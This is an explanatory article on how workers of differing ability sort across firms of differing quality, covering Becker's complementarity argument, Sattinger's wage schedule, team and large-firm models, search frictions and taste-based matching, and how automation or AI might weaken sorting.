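# Sorting of able workers into better firms, and how a technology shock could weaken it

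## What does it mean for workers to be sorted across firms by ability?

In labour economics, sorting is the way workers of differing ability are distributed across firms of differing quality. Ability is a worker's general productive capacity, which carries over from one employer to the next. Firm quality is whatever makes one firm more productive than another with the same worker, such as technology, management or capital. If abler workers tend to work at better firms, economists call the pattern positive assortative matching. If they tend to work at worse firms, it is negative assortative matching, and if ability and firm quality are unrelated, matching is random.

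Recent evidence suggests that abler workers tend to work at better firms, though the strength of the pattern depends a good deal on the method. Borovičková (2023), in *Sorting in the Labor Market*, estimates the correlation between worker and firm types at about 0.44 for Austrian men, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend* (2026), which uses an older measure, reports that the correlation in Denmark rose from 0.06 to 0.18 between 1980 and 2019. Both papers infer worker ability and firm quality from pay, because no official register records either.

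Automation and artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken this pattern. If a technology lets an ordinary worker do a job about as well as an excellent one, good firms may have less reason to seek out excellent workers. Whether sorting would then weaken depends on why abler workers go to better firms. Eeckhout (2018), in a review also titled *Sorting in the Labor Market*, names two fundamental questions: whether the particular combination of workers and firms affects output, and how the market arrives at that combination. An example with two workers and two firms illustrates the first question.

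### Two workers and two firms

In a simple example, one worker has ability 1 and another has ability 2, while one firm has quality 1 and another has quality 2. Each firm has room for one worker, and output is ability times firm quality. Matching by rank puts the more able worker in the better firm, where the pair produces 2 × 2 = 4. The other pair produces 1 × 1 = 1, so the total is 5. Under the reverse pairing, each firm produces 2, for a total of 4. The difference of 1 is the gain from sorting. Random matching yields 5 half the time and 4 the other half, or 4.5 on average.

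The gain exists because ability is worth more at the better firm. Swapping the less able worker for the abler one raises output from 2 to 4 at the better firm, but only from 1 to 2 at the other. This property is complementarity: extra ability raises output more at a better firm. Write output as f(x, y), where x is ability and y is firm quality. The gain from sorting is then

[f(2, 2) − f(1, 2)] − [f(2, 1) − f(1, 1)],

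which is the value of the extra ability at the better firm minus its value at the other one, here 2 − 1. When ability and quality vary smoothly, the corresponding condition is a positive cross-derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y > 0. Economists also call such a production function supermodular.

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, worked out this condition for husbands and wives, and listed the matching of "more able workers and more able firms" among its other uses. Becker notes that the economist John Hicks had already asserted the claim about workers, "without offering any proof".

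Competition tends to favour the arrangement with the largest total output across all pairs, which may not include the single most productive pair. In one of Becker's examples, the first man would produce 8 with the first woman and 4 with the second, while the second man would produce 9 and 7. Matching the second man with the first woman produces 9 but leaves a pair that produces 4, for a total of 13. The other arrangement yields 8 + 7 = 15. Legros and Newman (1997) explain in *Monotone Matching in Perfect and Imperfect Worlds* that complementarity lets an abler worker outbid a less able one for the place at the better firm.

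Ability and firm quality need not be complements, however. Eeckhout and Kircher (2011), in *Identifying Sorting*, give consultants as the standard example of negative matching, since the firms currently performing worst may have the most use for the best consultants. In one of their production functions, x(1 − y) + y, ability x and firm quality y both lie between 0 and 1. A better firm produces more with any worker whose ability is below 1, but an extra unit of ability adds 1 − y, which shrinks as the firm gets better. Total output is therefore highest when the ablest workers go to the weakest firms.

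### When ability matters but the pairing does not

If output is instead ability plus firm quality, matching by rank yields (2 + 2) + (1 + 1) = 6. The reverse pairing yields (2 + 1) + (1 + 2) = 6, so sorting adds no output.

| | Ability × firm quality | Ability + firm quality |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output from the abler worker at the better firm | 2 | 1 |
| Extra output from the abler worker at the other firm | 1 | 1 |
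| Total output, matching by rank | 5 | 6 |
| Total output, reverse pairing | 4 | 6 |
| Gain from sorting | 1 | 0 |

Ability still matters in the additive case. The abler worker produces 1 more than the other at either firm, and either firm would pay extra for that. But the better firm gains no more from hiring the abler worker than the other firm does. Becker states more generally that if raising both traits together adds exactly as much as the two separate increases combined, every arrangement of partners gives the same total output.

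Real production presumably has something of both. Eeckhout and Kircher allow for this with an output function of the form

a·x^θ·y^θ + h(x) + g(y).

The term h(x) is the part of a worker's contribution that is the same at any firm, and g(y) is the part of a firm's contribution that is the same with any worker. The multiplicative term, whose weight is a, measures how much ability and firm quality reinforce each other. Only this term affects which workers should work at which firms. When a is close to zero, assigning workers to firms at random loses little output, however large h(x) is. Able workers can therefore earn much more than others even in a labour market where sorting would add almost no output.

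### Coworkers and occupations

The sorting of able workers into better firms differs from coworker sorting, which is the tendency of people of similar ability to work at the same firm, whatever its quality. Suppose two firms each hire two people from a pool with abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4. If one firm hires 3 and 4 and the other hires 1 and 2, coworkers are as similar in ability as the pool allows, but the two firms may be equally good, or the abler pair may work at the worse one. If instead the better firm hires 2 and 4 and the other hires 1 and 3, average ability is 3 at the better firm and 2 at the other. Abler workers then tend to be at the better firm, which is called positive assortative matching, even though both firms employ people of mixed ability.

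Coworker sorting can arise even when firms start out identical. In *Superstar Teams*, Freund (2024) models such firms assembling teams of workers with specialized skills. A talented worker contributes more alongside talented colleagues, so a firm that already employs one can outbid others for the next, and talented workers end up concentrated in a few firms. This complementarity between coworkers' abilities is distinct from the complementarity between ability and firm quality, and a technology could weaken either one without changing the other.

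*Competitive Many-to-One Matching* (Kolotilin and Wolitzky, 2026) models two opposing influences on sorting. In its main case, a firm's output depends on its productivity and the average skill of its workforce. Complementarity between the two draws the best workers to the best firms. But each further rise in a firm's average skill may add less output than the one before, which makes it wasteful to concentrate talent in one firm. If complementarity is stronger, the best firms hire only the best workers. If diminishing returns are stronger, firms hire workers of mixed ability, although the more productive firms still have a higher average. A wide range of abilities within a firm is therefore not evidence against sorting.

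The distinction also matters for reading statistics. *Firming Up Inequality* (2018) attributes the widening of earnings differences between US firms from 1978 to 2013 about equally to two changes: high-wage workers became more likely to work at high-wage firms, and similar workers became more likely to work at the same firms.

Sorting into occupations is also different from sorting across firms. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models workers who have several distinct skills and choose an occupation by weighing its pay, what they would learn in it and the cost of switching. Each occupation has a single representative firm, so the model can predict who becomes an engineer but not which engineers work at the best firms.

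People in high-paying occupations can work for low-paying employers, and vice versa. Wilmers and Aeppli (2021), in *Consolidated Advantage*, contrast a software engineer at a profitable technology company, whose occupation and workplace both pay well, with a child psychologist at a low-paying school. A janitor at a well-paying corporate headquarters has a low-paying occupation in a high-paying workplace. These examples compare pay, which is an imperfect measure of worker ability and firm quality because licensing rules and unions can also raise it.

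### Why the pattern matters for output and pay

In the multiplicative example, the same two workers and two firms produce a quarter more when they match by rank than when they match in reverse. Eeckhout and Kircher mention that this can matter for unemployment insurance policy. Giving people the means to wait for the right job can be worthwhile when complementarity is strong, but when it is nearly absent, the first offer will do about as well.

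The output at stake in an actual economy may be much smaller than a quarter, because a working labour market is far from the reverse pairing. *An Empirical Model of Wage Dispersion with Sorting*, which fits a model to linked records of workers and employers, estimates that a planner could raise output, net of the cost of searching, by 1.4% above the market's level. That figure measures the remaining room for improvement, not what the economy would lose if existing sorting disappeared.

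Sorting also affects how much pay differs between people and between firms. Suppose a less able worker earns 20 an hour at the lesser firm. A more able worker earns 10 more than the other at either firm, and the better firm pays anyone 5 more. If the more able worker works at the better firm, they earn 35 and 20, a gap of 15. If they swap jobs, they earn 30 and 25, a gap of 5. The average wage is 27.5 in both cases, and neither the reward for ability nor the firm's extra pay has changed. Borovičková describes this mechanism when she links stronger sorting to a wider gap between high and low earners.

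*An Empirical Model of Wage Dispersion with Sorting* attributes 40% of the variation in wages to sorting, 30% to differences between workers and 20% to differences between firms. Wilmers and Aeppli find a similar mechanism between occupations and workplaces. They attribute about two-thirds of the rise in US wage inequality since 1999 to a growing overlap between well-paid occupations and well-paying workplaces.

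When some firms pay everyone more, moving the ablest people into those firms increases wage inequality, even if output is additive and so the move produces nothing extra. Evidence that sorting raises inequality is therefore weak evidence of complementarity between workers and firms.

### Three meanings of "firms care less about ability"

People who predict that a new technology will make firms care less about ability may mean any of three changes, which affect sorting differently. The multiplicative example, in which the extra ability is worth 2 at the better firm and 1 at the other, is enough to distinguish them.

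If the value of ability falls by the same amount of output at every firm, the gain from sorting does not change. For example, a drop of half a unit leaves ability worth 1.5 at the better firm and 0.5 at the other. The gain from sorting, 1.5 − 0.5, is still 1, so the case for putting the abler worker in the better firm is as strong as before. But the abler worker has less of an advantage over the other and can expect to lose some pay. An equal percentage cut would reduce the gain from sorting, because the better firm loses more output. Halving the original values of 2 and 1 leaves 1 and 0.5, and the gain falls to 0.5.

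Research on whether AI lowers the reward for skill often does not establish which of these has happened. Althoff and Reichardt model what they call simplification, in which AI reduces the skill a task requires. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. Their model has one representative firm per occupation, so this result does not show whether able workers would leave the better firms within an occupation.

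A second possibility is that the value of ability falls most at the best firms. If it drops from 2 to 1 at the better firm and stays at 1 at the other, sorting no longer raises output, although ability is still worth something at both. If it drops below 1, output is higher when the abler workers are at the worse firm. Standardization, a technical change that makes the output of a task depend on the firm's technology and not on the worker's know-how, could have this effect. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) models the output of a job as z^s·ω^(1−s), where z is the quality of the firm's technology, ω is how good the worker is at that job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. As s approaches 1, the effect of ω on output disappears. If the best firms standardize furthest, they will have less reason to look for better workers. The model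 needs adapting before it applies to sorting by ability, because its workers are identical until they meet a firm, and ω is specific to each match.

Finally, ability may become harder to observe while remaining as valuable as before at every firm. Before hiring, employers rely on signals of ability, such as a degree or a cover letter. Suppose the only signal lets employers correctly identify the abler of the two workers three times in four. Expected output under matching by rank is then 4.75 instead of 5. With no signal, it is 4.5, the same as under random matching. *Inefficient labor market sorting* considers the opposite change, with a theory in which management practices that help firms identify and use talented workers cause talent to sort across firms. The practices are costly, so not every firm adopts them. Employers may also learn more about workers' ability after hiring them, a process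 central to the models in *Identifying Uncertainty, Learning about Productivity, and Human Capital Acquisition*. To the extent that they do, workers who start at the wrong firm can still move to the right one.

A loss of information and a loss of complementarity can look the same from outside, because both leave able workers scattered across good and bad firms. A perfect test of ability would raise expected output from 4.5 to 5 if employers merely could not see ability, but it would not change output if the best firms had no special use for ability, because the total would be the same whichever firm the abler worker joined.

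## Why would competition match the ablest workers with the best firms?

A firm that gains more from ability than its rivals do can outbid them for able workers. Becker first published the full argument in 1973. It requires only that workers and firms accept better offers when they get them, not that anyone aim for the largest total output.

In the multiplicative example, the reverse pairing puts the abler of the two workers at the lesser of the two firms. If the workers traded places, output would rise by 2 at the better firm and fall by 1 at the other. If the abler worker costs 1.5 more to employ, the better firm would pay 1.5 more for 2 extra units of output, and the lesser firm would save 1.5 while losing only 1. Both firms would gain 0.5, so both want the trade.

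The same trade would happen whatever the starting wage gap. If the gap started below 1, the better firm could keep raising its offer until the gap reached 1, when the lesser firm would stop matching it. If the gap started above 2, neither firm would think the abler worker worth the extra pay, and the gap would shrink. The argument requires only complementarity, and it applies to any two pairs in a larger market where the abler worker has the worse employer. The only lasting arrangement therefore matches workers to firms in order of rank.

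Becker also proves that, with or without complementarity, an arrangement that nobody wants to leave must have the largest total output. The proof has three steps.

1. In every existing pair, the wage and the profit add up to what the pair produces.
2. For any worker and firm that are not together, the worker's current wage plus the firm's current profit must be at least what they could produce together. Otherwise they could leave their partners and both gain.
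3. Take any rival arrangement and add up these inequalities over its pairs. One side is the sum of all current wages and profits, which equals current output. The other side is the rival arrangement's output, so it cannot be larger.

In Becker's marriage example, the first couple produces 8, which can be split as 3 for the man and 5 for the woman. The second couple produces 7, which can be split as 5 for the man and 2 for the woman. The second man and the first woman already receive 10 in total and would produce only 9 together, so they can't both gain by pairing up. Becker treats each couple as a two-person firm in which either partner could be the "entrepreneur" who hires the other, so the result is the same whether firms choose workers or workers choose firms.

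The argument assumes that everyone knows what each possible pair would produce and that changing partners takes no time or money. Without search frictions (the time and expense of finding a partner), even slight complementarity leads to perfect sorting. If output were x + y + 0.01xy, where x is ability and y is firm quality, the better firm would still outbid the other for the abler worker, though only by a tiny margin. A technology that weakened complementarity without removing it would lower the gain from sorting and change wages, but every worker would stay at the same firm.

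### How pay rises with ability

With two workers, any wage gap between 1 and 2 keeps both at their current firms. With many workers whose abilities differ only slightly from one to the next, the range narrows to a single value. The economist Michael Sattinger worked out the resulting wages in a 1979 article, using a model in which each firm employs one worker. Heckman (2023) sets out the derivation in *Notes on "Differential Rents and the Distribution of Earnings"*.

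A firm of quality y takes the wage schedule w(x) as given and chooses the ability x that makes its profit, f(x, y) − w(x), as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more ability adds exactly as much to output as to the wage:

w′(x) = ∂f(x, y)/∂x.

In this equation, y is the quality of the firm that employs workers of ability x. The wage therefore rises with ability at a rate equal to ability's marginal product at that firm. If the wage rose more slowly, the firm would hire someone abler, and if it rose faster, the firm would hire someone less able.

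Sorting follows from the same equation. Moving up the ability scale changes both x and the firm y that goes with it, so differentiating both sides gives

w″(x) − ∂²f/∂x² = (∂²f/∂x∂y) · (dy/dx).

The left side must be positive for the firm's choice to be a maximum. If ability and firm quality are complements, the cross-derivative is also positive, so dy/dx must be positive, which means abler workers work at better firms.

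To find out exactly who works where, count down from the top. With as many firms as workers, the worker at the 90th percentile of ability works at the firm at the 90th percentile of quality. The least able worker in the market earns what they could get outside it, and adding up the slopes from there gives everyone else's wage:

w(x) = w(x₀) + ∫ ∂f(s, y(s))/∂s ds, from x₀ to x.

Here x₀ is the lowest ability in the market, y(s) is the firm that employs workers of ability s, and the derivative holds firm quality fixed. Profits follow the same rule, with the marginal product of firm quality replacing the marginal product of ability.

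Suppose output is xy, ability x and firm quality y are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are equal numbers of workers and firms, and the least able worker could earn nothing outside these firms. Workers and firms then match by rank, so a worker of ability x works at a firm of quality y = x. The marginal product of ability is y, so the wage rises with ability at rate x and equals x²/2. Each pair produces x², so the worker receives half the output and the firm keeps the other half as profit.

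At these wages, a firm of quality 0.5 does best by hiring a worker of ability 0.5:

| Ability hired | Output | Wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.094 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The ablest worker would double this firm's output, but would produce twice as much at the best firm, which has bid the wage up to 0.5. Average output per pair is 1/3 in this market, compared with 1/4 under random matching and 1/6 if the ablest workers were matched with the worst firms.

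Pay rises faster than ability in the example. A worker of ability 1 is twice as able as one of ability 0.5 but earns four times as much, because the abler worker also works at a firm that is twice as good. If firm quality ran from 0 to 2 instead, a worker of ability x would work at a firm of quality 2x and earn x². Every wage would double without any change in the workers. Kolotilin and Wolitzky credit the general result to Marko Terviö, who showed in 2008 that better firms widen the pay differences between workers. Heckman connects Sattinger's model to the economist Arthur Pigou's question of why earnings are not distributed in the same way as ability. When firms differ more than workers do, earnings can be more unequal than ability. Heckman attributes this effect to "superfirms" rather than "superstars".

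In the additive case, where output is x + y, the same rule makes the wage x, so a firm of quality y earns a profit of y whichever worker it hires.

### Teams of similar and mixed ability

How much a worker adds to a firm's output can depend on the firm's other workers. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, production consists of several tasks with one worker on each, and a worker's ability q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of everyone else's work. Hiring two mediocre workers for a task cannot replace hiring one good one.

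If two firms have two tasks each, and four workers have abilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, teams matched by ability produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed teams produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already employs one of the 0.9 workers gains 0.36 by replacing a 0.5 colleague with the other 0.9 worker. A firm whose first worker has an ability of 0.5 gains only 0.20 from the same replacement, so it loses the bidding. Small differences in ability have larger effects when there are many tasks. With ten tasks, a team of workers at 0.99 preserves 90% of the product's value, and a team at 0.95 preserves 60%.

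So far the two firms are equally good, so the only sorting is between coworkers. If firm quality also multiplies output, the best team goes to the best firm. With firm qualities of 2 and 1, the four workers produce 2 × 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.87 when the abler pair is at the better firm, and 1.31 when that pair is at the other firm. Two mixed teams together produce 1.35. As Boerma, Tsyvinski and Zimin (2021) explain in *Sorting with Team Formation*, Kremer's result extends Becker's argument to teams, so that better firms have better workers and everyone within a firm has the same ability.

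That last prediction is too strong. Boerma and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of the variation in US log earnings lies within firms. Pay can differ for reasons other than ability, but so large a share is hard to reconcile with teams of identical workers. Their model drops the assumption that every worker has to succeed, and a team solves its problem if at least one member knows the solution. Suppose two of the same four workers each solve a problem with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.5. Two pairs of like ability solve 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 problems on average, while two mixed pairs solve 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90. Mixed pairs do better because a second excellent worker adds little when the first has probably already found the answer.

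Better firms still get better teams in this model, but not necessarily better individual members. An excellent firm may employ a very able worker alongside a weak one. Sorting of individuals is then neither positive nor negative, even though every firm would prefer abler workers at the same wage.

Mixed teams can also arise when jobs within the firm differ. Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, model firms with a manager of ability m and an assistant of ability a, who together produce output a·m². Each person's ability still makes the other's more valuable, but output is more sensitive to the manager's, so the abler of the two should manage.

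Suppose there are two workers of ability 2 and two of ability 3. Teams of like ability produce 2³ + 3³ = 35, while mixed teams, each with the abler worker as manager, produce 2 × (2 × 3²) = 36. If the abilities are 1 and 2 instead, like teams produce 9 and mixed teams only 8. Complementarity favours putting similar people together, but the roles differ, so it is wasteful to use a first-rate manager as an assistant. The gain from complementarity exceeds this loss only when the abler worker is more than about 1.62 times as able as the other.

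Kremer and Maskin use this to explain how a wider spread of ability could move workers from firms like General Motors, which employed people at many skill levels, to firms with more uniform workforces, such as Microsoft and McDonald's. Workers in the middle of the ability range can choose between roles. For example, a business school graduate might take a junior post among very able colleagues at an investment bank or a more senior one at a less prestigious firm.

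The spread of ability also determines who benefits when middling workers improve. In Kremer and Maskin's example with three levels of ability and plenty of workers in the middle, an assistant of low ability L who works for a manager of middling ability M earns LM² − M³/2. This wage rises with M until M is a third higher than L. It then falls, because further increases in M add more to what managers could earn by working with each other than to what they produce with the assistant.

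Kremer and Maskin's model undermines the idea that complementarity alone is enough to bring workers of similar ability together. Its teams of mixed ability are not evidence that able workers avoid better firms, because all firms in the model have the same technology.

### More workers or better workers

The models above fix the number of jobs in a firm. A firm that can choose its size can also make up for modest ability by hiring more people. Eeckhout and Kircher (2018), in *Assortative Matching with Large Firms*, derive a condition for sorting that takes this choice into account and includes Becker's as a special case.

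In the working version of the paper, Eeckhout and Kircher (2012) write output as F(x, y, l, r). As before, x is the workers' ability and y is firm quality. The number of workers of that ability is l, and r is the amount of the firm's own resources, such as managers' time, that goes to them. Doubling both l and r doubles output, but doubling only one of them does not. Abler workers work at better firms, whatever the mix of workers and firms in the economy, if

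F_xy · F_lr ≥ F_yl · F_xr

holds strictly at all values of the four variables. Each subscripted term is a cross-derivative, which measures how the value of one thing changes with the amount of another:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F_xy | How much more extra ability adds when the firm is better |
| F_lr | How much more an extra worker adds when there are more resources to go round |
| F_yl | How much more an extra worker adds when the firm is better |
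| F_xr | How much more extra ability adds when workers get more resources |

Becker's complementarity is F_xy, and F_lr is always positive under these assumptions. The right-hand side captures the forces that work against positive sorting. Suppose better firms are good at running a large workforce, so F_yl is high. They will want many workers, and each worker will get little of the managers' time. If abler workers make the most use of that time, so that F_xr is also high, they may be worth more at a lesser firm with fewer staff. The best firms will then hire many workers rather than the ablest ones, unless F_xy is large enough to make ability worth the higher wages.

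If able workers need less attention than others, F_xr is negative. As long as better firms also gain more from an extra worker, the right-hand side is negative too, and sorting is positive even if F_xy is zero. Eeckhout and Kircher treat the sign of F_xr as an empirical question and draw a comparison with teachers, who typically spend more time with weaker pupils.

The option of hiring more people can completely cancel the effect of complementarity on sorting. Suppose output is xy·√(lr), which multiplies the earlier example by a term for the number of workers and the firm's resources. One worker of ability 2 now produces as much as four workers of ability 1 at any firm. If the abler worker also costs four times as much, every firm is indifferent between the two options, so competition does not draw able workers to the best firms. Both sides of the condition equal xy/4, even though extra ability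 is still worth more at a better firm when the number of workers is held constant. Becker's condition applies again when firms cannot substitute numbers for ability, for instance because a post has room for only one person.

Eeckhout and Kircher illustrate the two possibilities with retailing and management consulting. Cash registers and inventories are easy to operate, so a chain such as Walmart gains little from abler shop staff, while its central systems let skilled managers supervise very many people. The model then predicts that the best firms will be very large and employ mostly low-skilled workers, which is negative sorting. In consulting, managers' and subordinates' skills strongly reinforce each other and it is harder for a manager to supervise more people, so the best firms hire the best people and are only moderately larger than the rest. The paper does not estimate the four terms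 for either industry.

Under this condition, technology can weaken sorting in a way that the one-worker model cannot represent. Better monitoring software might let good firms manage more people without making ability less useful. F_yl would then rise, and the best firms might prefer a larger workforce to an abler one. Sattinger's wage rule still holds, so the slope of the wage equals the marginal product of ability per worker at the worker's firm. A corrigendum by Eeckhout, Kircher and colleagues fixes a sign error in two applications where firms also invest in general-purpose capital, but leaves the main condition unchanged.

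### When firms hire uniform or mixed workforces

Eeckhout and Kircher assume that workers of different ability in the same firm do not affect each other's output, so their model does not explain why a firm might want a mixture of abilities. Kolotilin and Wolitzky instead fix the size of the workforce and let coworkers affect output through its average ability. Their 2026 paper gives an exact test for whether complementarity outweighs diminishing returns to average ability.

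The test starts with each firm employing workers of a single ability, with abler workers at better firms. If extra ability is worth at least as much at better firms as at lesser ones, each firm's workforce stays uniform. If it is worth less at better firms, total output rises when some able workers move to lesser firms and some less able workers move to better ones.

For example, let output be z + yz − z²/2, where y is firm quality and z is average ability, so that a little extra average ability is worth 1 + y − z per unit. Suppose firm quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ability from 0.25 to 0.75. If each firm hires workers of a single ability, matched by rank, the best firm has an average of 0.75. Extra ability is then worth 1.25 there and 0.75 at the worst firm, so nobody gains by mixing workers of different ability. If the two ranges are reversed, ability is more spread out than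 firm quality. Matching by rank would then give the best firm, with quality 0.75, only workers of ability 1, and extra ability would be worth 0.75 there and 1.25 at the worst firm. Firms therefore mix workers until extra ability is worth the same everywhere. Average ability then runs from 0.25 at the worst firm to 0.75 at the best.

Some firms in a market can have uniform workforces while others mix abilities. For example, if firm quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 but low-ability workers are plentiful and high-ability workers scarce, firms with quality below 0.25 have uniform workforces and only firms above that level mix. With constant or increasing returns to average ability, nothing opposes complementarity, so workforces are always uniform. Kolotilin and Wolitzky place Kremer's O-ring model among these cases.

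Kolotilin and Wolitzky also qualify Kremer and Maskin's claim that a wider spread of ability breaks up mixed workforces. In one series of examples, they hold firms constant and move workers from the middle of the ability range towards its ends. As the spread widens, workforces go from partly mixed to uniform, and then to mixed at every firm. The effect of a wider spread of ability depends on how large that spread is relative to the differences between firms.

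Whether the best firms employ the widest mix of abilities depends on how workers' abilities combine. If star performers count for more at better firms, those firms tend to employ both very able and much less able people, while lesser firms hire from the middle. The pattern reverses if the weakest member counts for more at better firms.

In Sattinger's model, a larger supply of very able workers does not lower the pay of anyone less able. But if firms care about the average ability of their workers, they can replace a worker of middling ability with a mix of stronger and weaker ones. Middling workers then compete with very able ones, so the same increase in supply can lower their wages.

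Because firms can mix workers of different ability, sorting can also weaken by degrees, even without search frictions. Kolotilin and Wolitzky compare two economies in which firm quality runs from 0 to 1 and worker ability from 0.25 to 0.75. In the first, each firm's workers all have the same ability, and average ability runs from 0.25 at the worst firm to 0.75 at the best. In the second, complementarity is only a quarter as strong relative to diminishing returns, and the averages run from 0.375 to 0.625. The gap in average ability between the best and worst firms is then half as large, and some of the ablest workers are no longer at the top firms.

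## Why is sorting incomplete in practice, and what makes it weaker or stronger?

The frictionless model does not produce partial sorting when each job takes one worker, although it can when firms mix workers of different ability. Anderson and Smith (2022), in *The Comparative Statics of Sorting*, note that Becker's theory "allows just two conclusions", positive or negative assortative matching. Even slight complementarity between worker ability and firm quality sorts everyone by rank, so a technology that only weakens this complementarity changes wages but moves nobody. If complementarity turns slightly negative, the ablest workers go to the worst firms.

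Measured sorting lies well between those extremes. For example, Borovičková's correlation for Austrian men is about 0.44. A model that explains a correlation of this size must also allow a technology to change it slightly. Costly search and personal tastes both make that possible.

### Settling for a good enough match

Workers and firms rarely see all their options at once. In Eeckhout and Kircher's model in *Identifying Sorting*, each worker first meets one firm at random. The two can then stay together, or each can pay a search cost c and enter a frictionless market, which matches everyone by rank.

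Output is a·xy plus terms that do not depend on the pairing, where x is ability, y is firm quality and a is the strength of complementarity. By staying together, the worker and the firm forgo a(x − y)²/2 of the combined income they could earn in the frictionless market, but they save 2c in search costs. They therefore accept each other if

|x − y| ≤ 2√(c/a).

Suppose the search cost is 0.01 and a worker of ability 0.5 meets a firm of quality 0.9. If a = 1, they part because staying together would lose 0.08 in output and save only 0.02 in search costs. If a falls to 0.25, the loss falls to 0.02, and they are just willing to stay together. The acceptance range widens because a poor match now loses less output, while the search cost of finding a better one is unchanged.

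With the same search cost, and with ability and firm quality both ranging evenly from 0 to 1, the model implies:

| Strength of complementarity, a | Largest acceptable gap between ability and firm quality | First meetings that lead to a match | Correlation of ability and firm quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 36% | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 64% | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 86% | 0.47 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

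When a is 0.04, everyone accepts the first partner they meet and sorting disappears, even though ability is still worth more at better firms. The correlations in the first two rows are so high because of the unrealistic assumption that anyone who turns down a first match is certain to find the ideal one.

The acceptance range depends only on the ratio of the search cost, c, to complementarity, a. Doubling the search cost therefore weakens sorting exactly as much as halving complementarity, and a technology that halved both would leave sorting unchanged.

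### Why search calls for stronger complementarity

*Assortative Matching and Search* (Shimer and Smith, 2000) models matching without the perfect second stage. People meet potential partners at random while they search, and they produce nothing until they match. Two people match if their joint output is at least as large as the combined value of continuing to search. The only loss from searching is forgone output, so people who could produce more lose more.

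Because workers and firms now accept a range of partners, positive sorting needs a new definition. Suppose a less able worker and a better firm would accept each other, and so would a more able worker and a worse firm. Sorting is positive if the more able worker and the better firm would then also accept each other, as would the less able worker and the worse firm. Under this definition, the worst and best firms a worker can match with are at least as good as those a less able worker can match with.

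Becker's condition no longer guarantees this pattern. In a working-paper version, Shimer and Smith (1997) give two counterexamples in which any two people in a single population can match. In the first, output is (x + y)², which has a cross-derivative of 2 everywhere, so a frictionless market would sort perfectly. With search, however, people with types between 0.20 and 0.21 turn down their own type but match with people both above and below them.

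In the second example, output is x + y + xy, and people of the lowest types match with high types but not with each other. Someone of type 0 produces y with a partner of type y, so even they can gain by continuing to search. Two people of type 0 would produce nothing together, so both keep looking.

Chade, Eeckhout and Smith (2015), in *Search and Matching Models in Microeconomics*, explain that abler people lose more by waiting, so complementarity must be strong enough to make holding out for better partners worthwhile. Becker's condition, that ability is worth more with a better partner, is therefore not enough. The requirement depends on the type of search cost, however, and Becker's condition is sufficient again if everyone pays the same fixed cost, a result that Chade and colleagues credit to the economist Alp Atakan.

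When searching for a partner means losing time, Shimer and Smith's condition for sorting is that output, the logarithm of its first derivative and the logarithm of its cross-derivative must all be supermodular. In the working paper, the lowest type must also produce the same amount with every partner. The first-derivative condition means that a better partner must raise the value of extra ability by at least as large a percentage for abler people as for others. Output xy meets this condition because the percentage is the same for everyone. Output (x + y)² fails it, since improving the partner from 0.5 to 1 raises the value of extra ability by half for someone of type 0.5 but by only a third for someone of type 1.

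These conditions guarantee positive sorting no matter how slow the search is or what the mix of types is, but a particular labour market may sort positively without meeting them.

Search can also eliminate sorting if good jobs are not scarce. *Multidimensional Sorting Under Random Search* (Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay, 2016) models a market in which firms hire any worker who generates a surplus, and workers keep receiving offers while employed. If workers and jobs each differ along a single scale and every worker produces more in a better job, all workers rank jobs the same way and move up whenever they can. Able and less able workers then end up spread across firms in the same proportions. Complementarity does not affect who works where, because a good firm never has to turn down one worker to keep a place for an abler one.

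### When workers care about more than pay

Even a worker who could see every vacancy might turn down the best firm because of its location or the people who work there. In 2006, the economists Eugene Choo and Aloysius Siow built such unobserved tastes into a model of the marriage market. In a version with two kinds of worker and two kinds of firm, these tastes make sorting a matter of degree.

In a simple model, half the workers have ability 1 and half have ability 2, and jobs are split equally between firms of quality 1 and quality 2. Output is ability times firm quality, so an abler worker at the better firm and a less able worker at the other produce 5 in total. Swapping them would reduce that to 4, so the gain from sorting is 1. Firms have no tastes of their own, so competition makes an abler worker's extra pay equal to their extra output, which is 2 at the better firm and 1 at the other.

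The pay gain from moving to the better firm must therefore be 1 larger for an abler worker than for a less able one. All jobs must also be filled, so for every abler worker who chooses a lesser firm, a less able worker must choose a better one. If both groups have the same spread of tastes, this happens when abler workers earn 0.5 more at the better firm than at the lesser one, and less able workers earn 0.5 less there.

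Without personal tastes, every abler worker would take the extra 0.5. With them, some will give it up. If differences in taste follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the result is a logit model:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = k·G.

Here p is the share of workers at a firm of their own rank, G is the gain from sorting, and k is larger when tastes matter less. The left side is the log odds of matching by rank. Setting k to ln 3, or about 1.1, makes p equal to 75% when G is 1, which is a convenient benchmark rather than an estimate.

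| Extra output from the abler worker at the better firm | Extra output from the abler worker at the other firm | Gain from sorting | Workers at a firm of their own rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 37% |

Subtracting half a unit from the value of ability at both firms leaves the share of workers at a firm of their own rank at 75%, while halving that value at both firms reduces the share to 63%. If ability is worth no more at the better firm than at the other, workers choose firms by taste alone, and half of them end up at a firm of their own rank by chance.

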